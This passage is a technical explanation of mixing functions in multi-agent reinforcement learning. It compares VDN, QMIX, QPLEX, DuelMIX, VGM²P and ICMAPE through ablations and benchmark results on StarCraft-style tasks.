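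A new mixing function usually changes several things. Q+FIX built on VDN, for example, adds both b(s) and the agents' summed advantages multiplied by w(s, a) to the sum of utilities. The term with w lets the model represent joint values that are not additive. But b(s) may also help, by letting the model learn that some situations are better than others whatever the agents do. Without it, the utilities have to account for those differences using local information alone. Ordinary VDN lacks both terms, so comparing it with Q+FIX cannot show how much each contributes to Q+FIX's lead. Testing a version with w fixed at zero would separate them, because that version would keep b(s) but the effects of the agents' actions would be purely additive.

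Marchesini and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which they took information away from the mixing function. They trained four methods with the true state as the mixing function's input, then replaced the state with random numbers or with zeros. Returns in SMACLite range from 0 to 20, where 20 means that the team defeated all its enemies. Averaged over the three maps tested, the returns were:

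| Method | True state | Random numbers | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Qatten | 13.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| QPLEX | 16.7 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| DuelMIX | 18.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

On average, every method did worse without the state, and QMIX's performance dropped the most. But these runs used the settings chosen for the versions with the state. When Marchesini and colleagues tuned the altered versions of QMIX and QPLEX separately, most of the loss disappeared on 5s10z, the only map for which they report these results. QMIX scored 14.7 with zeros and 14.5 with random numbers, against 15.8 with the state. QPLEX scored 18.3 and 18.0, against 16.2.

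With zeros as input, QPLEX's weights can still depend on the joint action but not on the state. The model can therefore represent far fewer joint values than before, yet it earned at least as much reward. At least on this map, its performance did not depend on weights that adapt to the state. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the altered inputs may act as noise that encourages exploration. This explanation is more plausible for random numbers than for zeros, which add no noise of their own.

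DuelMIX had the highest returns on most of the seven SMACLite maps tested, with ten runs per method. Greater expressiveness is unlikely to explain this lead, because most of DuelMIX's extra freedom over QPLEX is in how it combines the agents' best values, and these do not affect which joint action ranks highest. Marchesini and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning each agent's best value separately from its advantages, which allows every training update to improve the estimate of the best value.

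Another test of DuelMIX used a box-pushing task on a 30-by-30 grid. Either of two agents can push a small box to the goal for a reward of 10, but moving the large box, worth 100, requires both. An agent that pushes the large box alone receives a penalty of 10, and each agent sees only the cell directly in front of it. Under the earlier methods, the agents wandered around before one of them delivered a small box. DuelMIX's agents went straight to the small boxes and pushed them at the same time. This was a clear improvement, but they still left the large box, which carried most of the available reward and was the part of the task that required coordination.

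When agents collect their own data, a method can outperform others because it explores better, even if it fits the data no more accurately. To remove this possible cause, Wang and colleagues also trained several methods on the same recorded battles from six StarCraft maps. A QMIX team had collected the data on five maps and a VDN team on the sixth. QPLEX performed best, VDN performed poorly, and QMIX was sometimes unstable, even on data from another QMIX team. This supports the view that a richer class is better at fitting data from many different policies. However, the methods also differed in network design, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of expressiveness.

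### Two design choices from 2026

Some designers still use sums with recorded data, despite the evidence that richer classes help there. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite the IGM property and use a plain sum of utilities, as in VDN. Their method, VGM²P, learns entirely from recorded data.

In VGM²P, each agent has a policy network that learns to imitate recorded actions. During training, the algorithm labels a recorded action as good if the agent's utility for it is at least as high as for an action sampled from the agent's current policy. After training, the agent conditions its network on the "good" label. The network generates an action in one step, which makes it faster than similar generative models that need many steps.

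This design requires less of the joint value than ordinary Q-learning does. The utilities only have to separate better recorded actions from worse ones. The learning target also uses next actions sampled from the policies, which imitate the data, instead of the joint action with the highest estimated value. The method is therefore less likely to rely on a joint action that is absent from the data and badly overestimated by the sum.

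An additive fit can still give the wrong labels. If the recorded data contained every joint action of the penalty game equally often, the best fit would rank A last for both agents. The algorithm would then label A as bad and train the agents to imitate B and C.

Pang and colleagues compared VGM²P with other offline methods on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | VGM²P's average return | Best other method |
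|---|---|---|
| Original StarCraft benchmark, 12 datasets | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| SMACv2, 3 datasets | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Simulated robots with several agents each, 12 datasets | 2,823 | 2,749 |

They suspect that the quality of the SMACv2 data caused the poor result there. Those datasets were recorded during training, so they contain data from many different policies. In theory, additive functions have trouble with such data, so using a sum may also have contributed. On a simulated robot with six agents, training the utilities through their sum worked better than training each agent's values independently. This supports joint training but does not show that a sum is better than a monotone or IGM-complete function.

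Hu, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *ICMAPE*, instead leave out value decomposition. In their setting, agents gather information about an unknown fact, such as the location of a signal source, and try to identify it with 90% accuracy in as few steps as possible. A central network estimates the probability of each possible answer from all the agents' data. The team receives a small penalty for every step and, when any agent decides to stop, a reward based on the central network's confidence.

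In one test, several agents choose among options with unknown capacities, and an option gives no reward when more agents choose it than it can support. The agents need to coordinate because they can only find out whether an option supports three agents if three of them choose it at the same time. The information gained when one more agent joins therefore depends on how many others have chosen the same option, and a sum of utilities cannot represent this.

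ICMAPE avoids this restriction by training a separate policy, called an actor, for each agent, which uses only that agent's local history. During training, central networks called critics use the joint history and all the agents' actions to estimate how good each action is. The actors choose actions directly, so the method needs neither a mixing function nor utilities that satisfy IGM. In tests on two artificial tasks and on measurements of nitrate levels in Maryland, ICMAPE reached the target accuracy in fewer steps.

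However, the coordination problem remains even without a mixing function. ICMAPE trains with MATD3, an extension of MADDPG, and MADDPG usually missed the best joint action in the penalty game.
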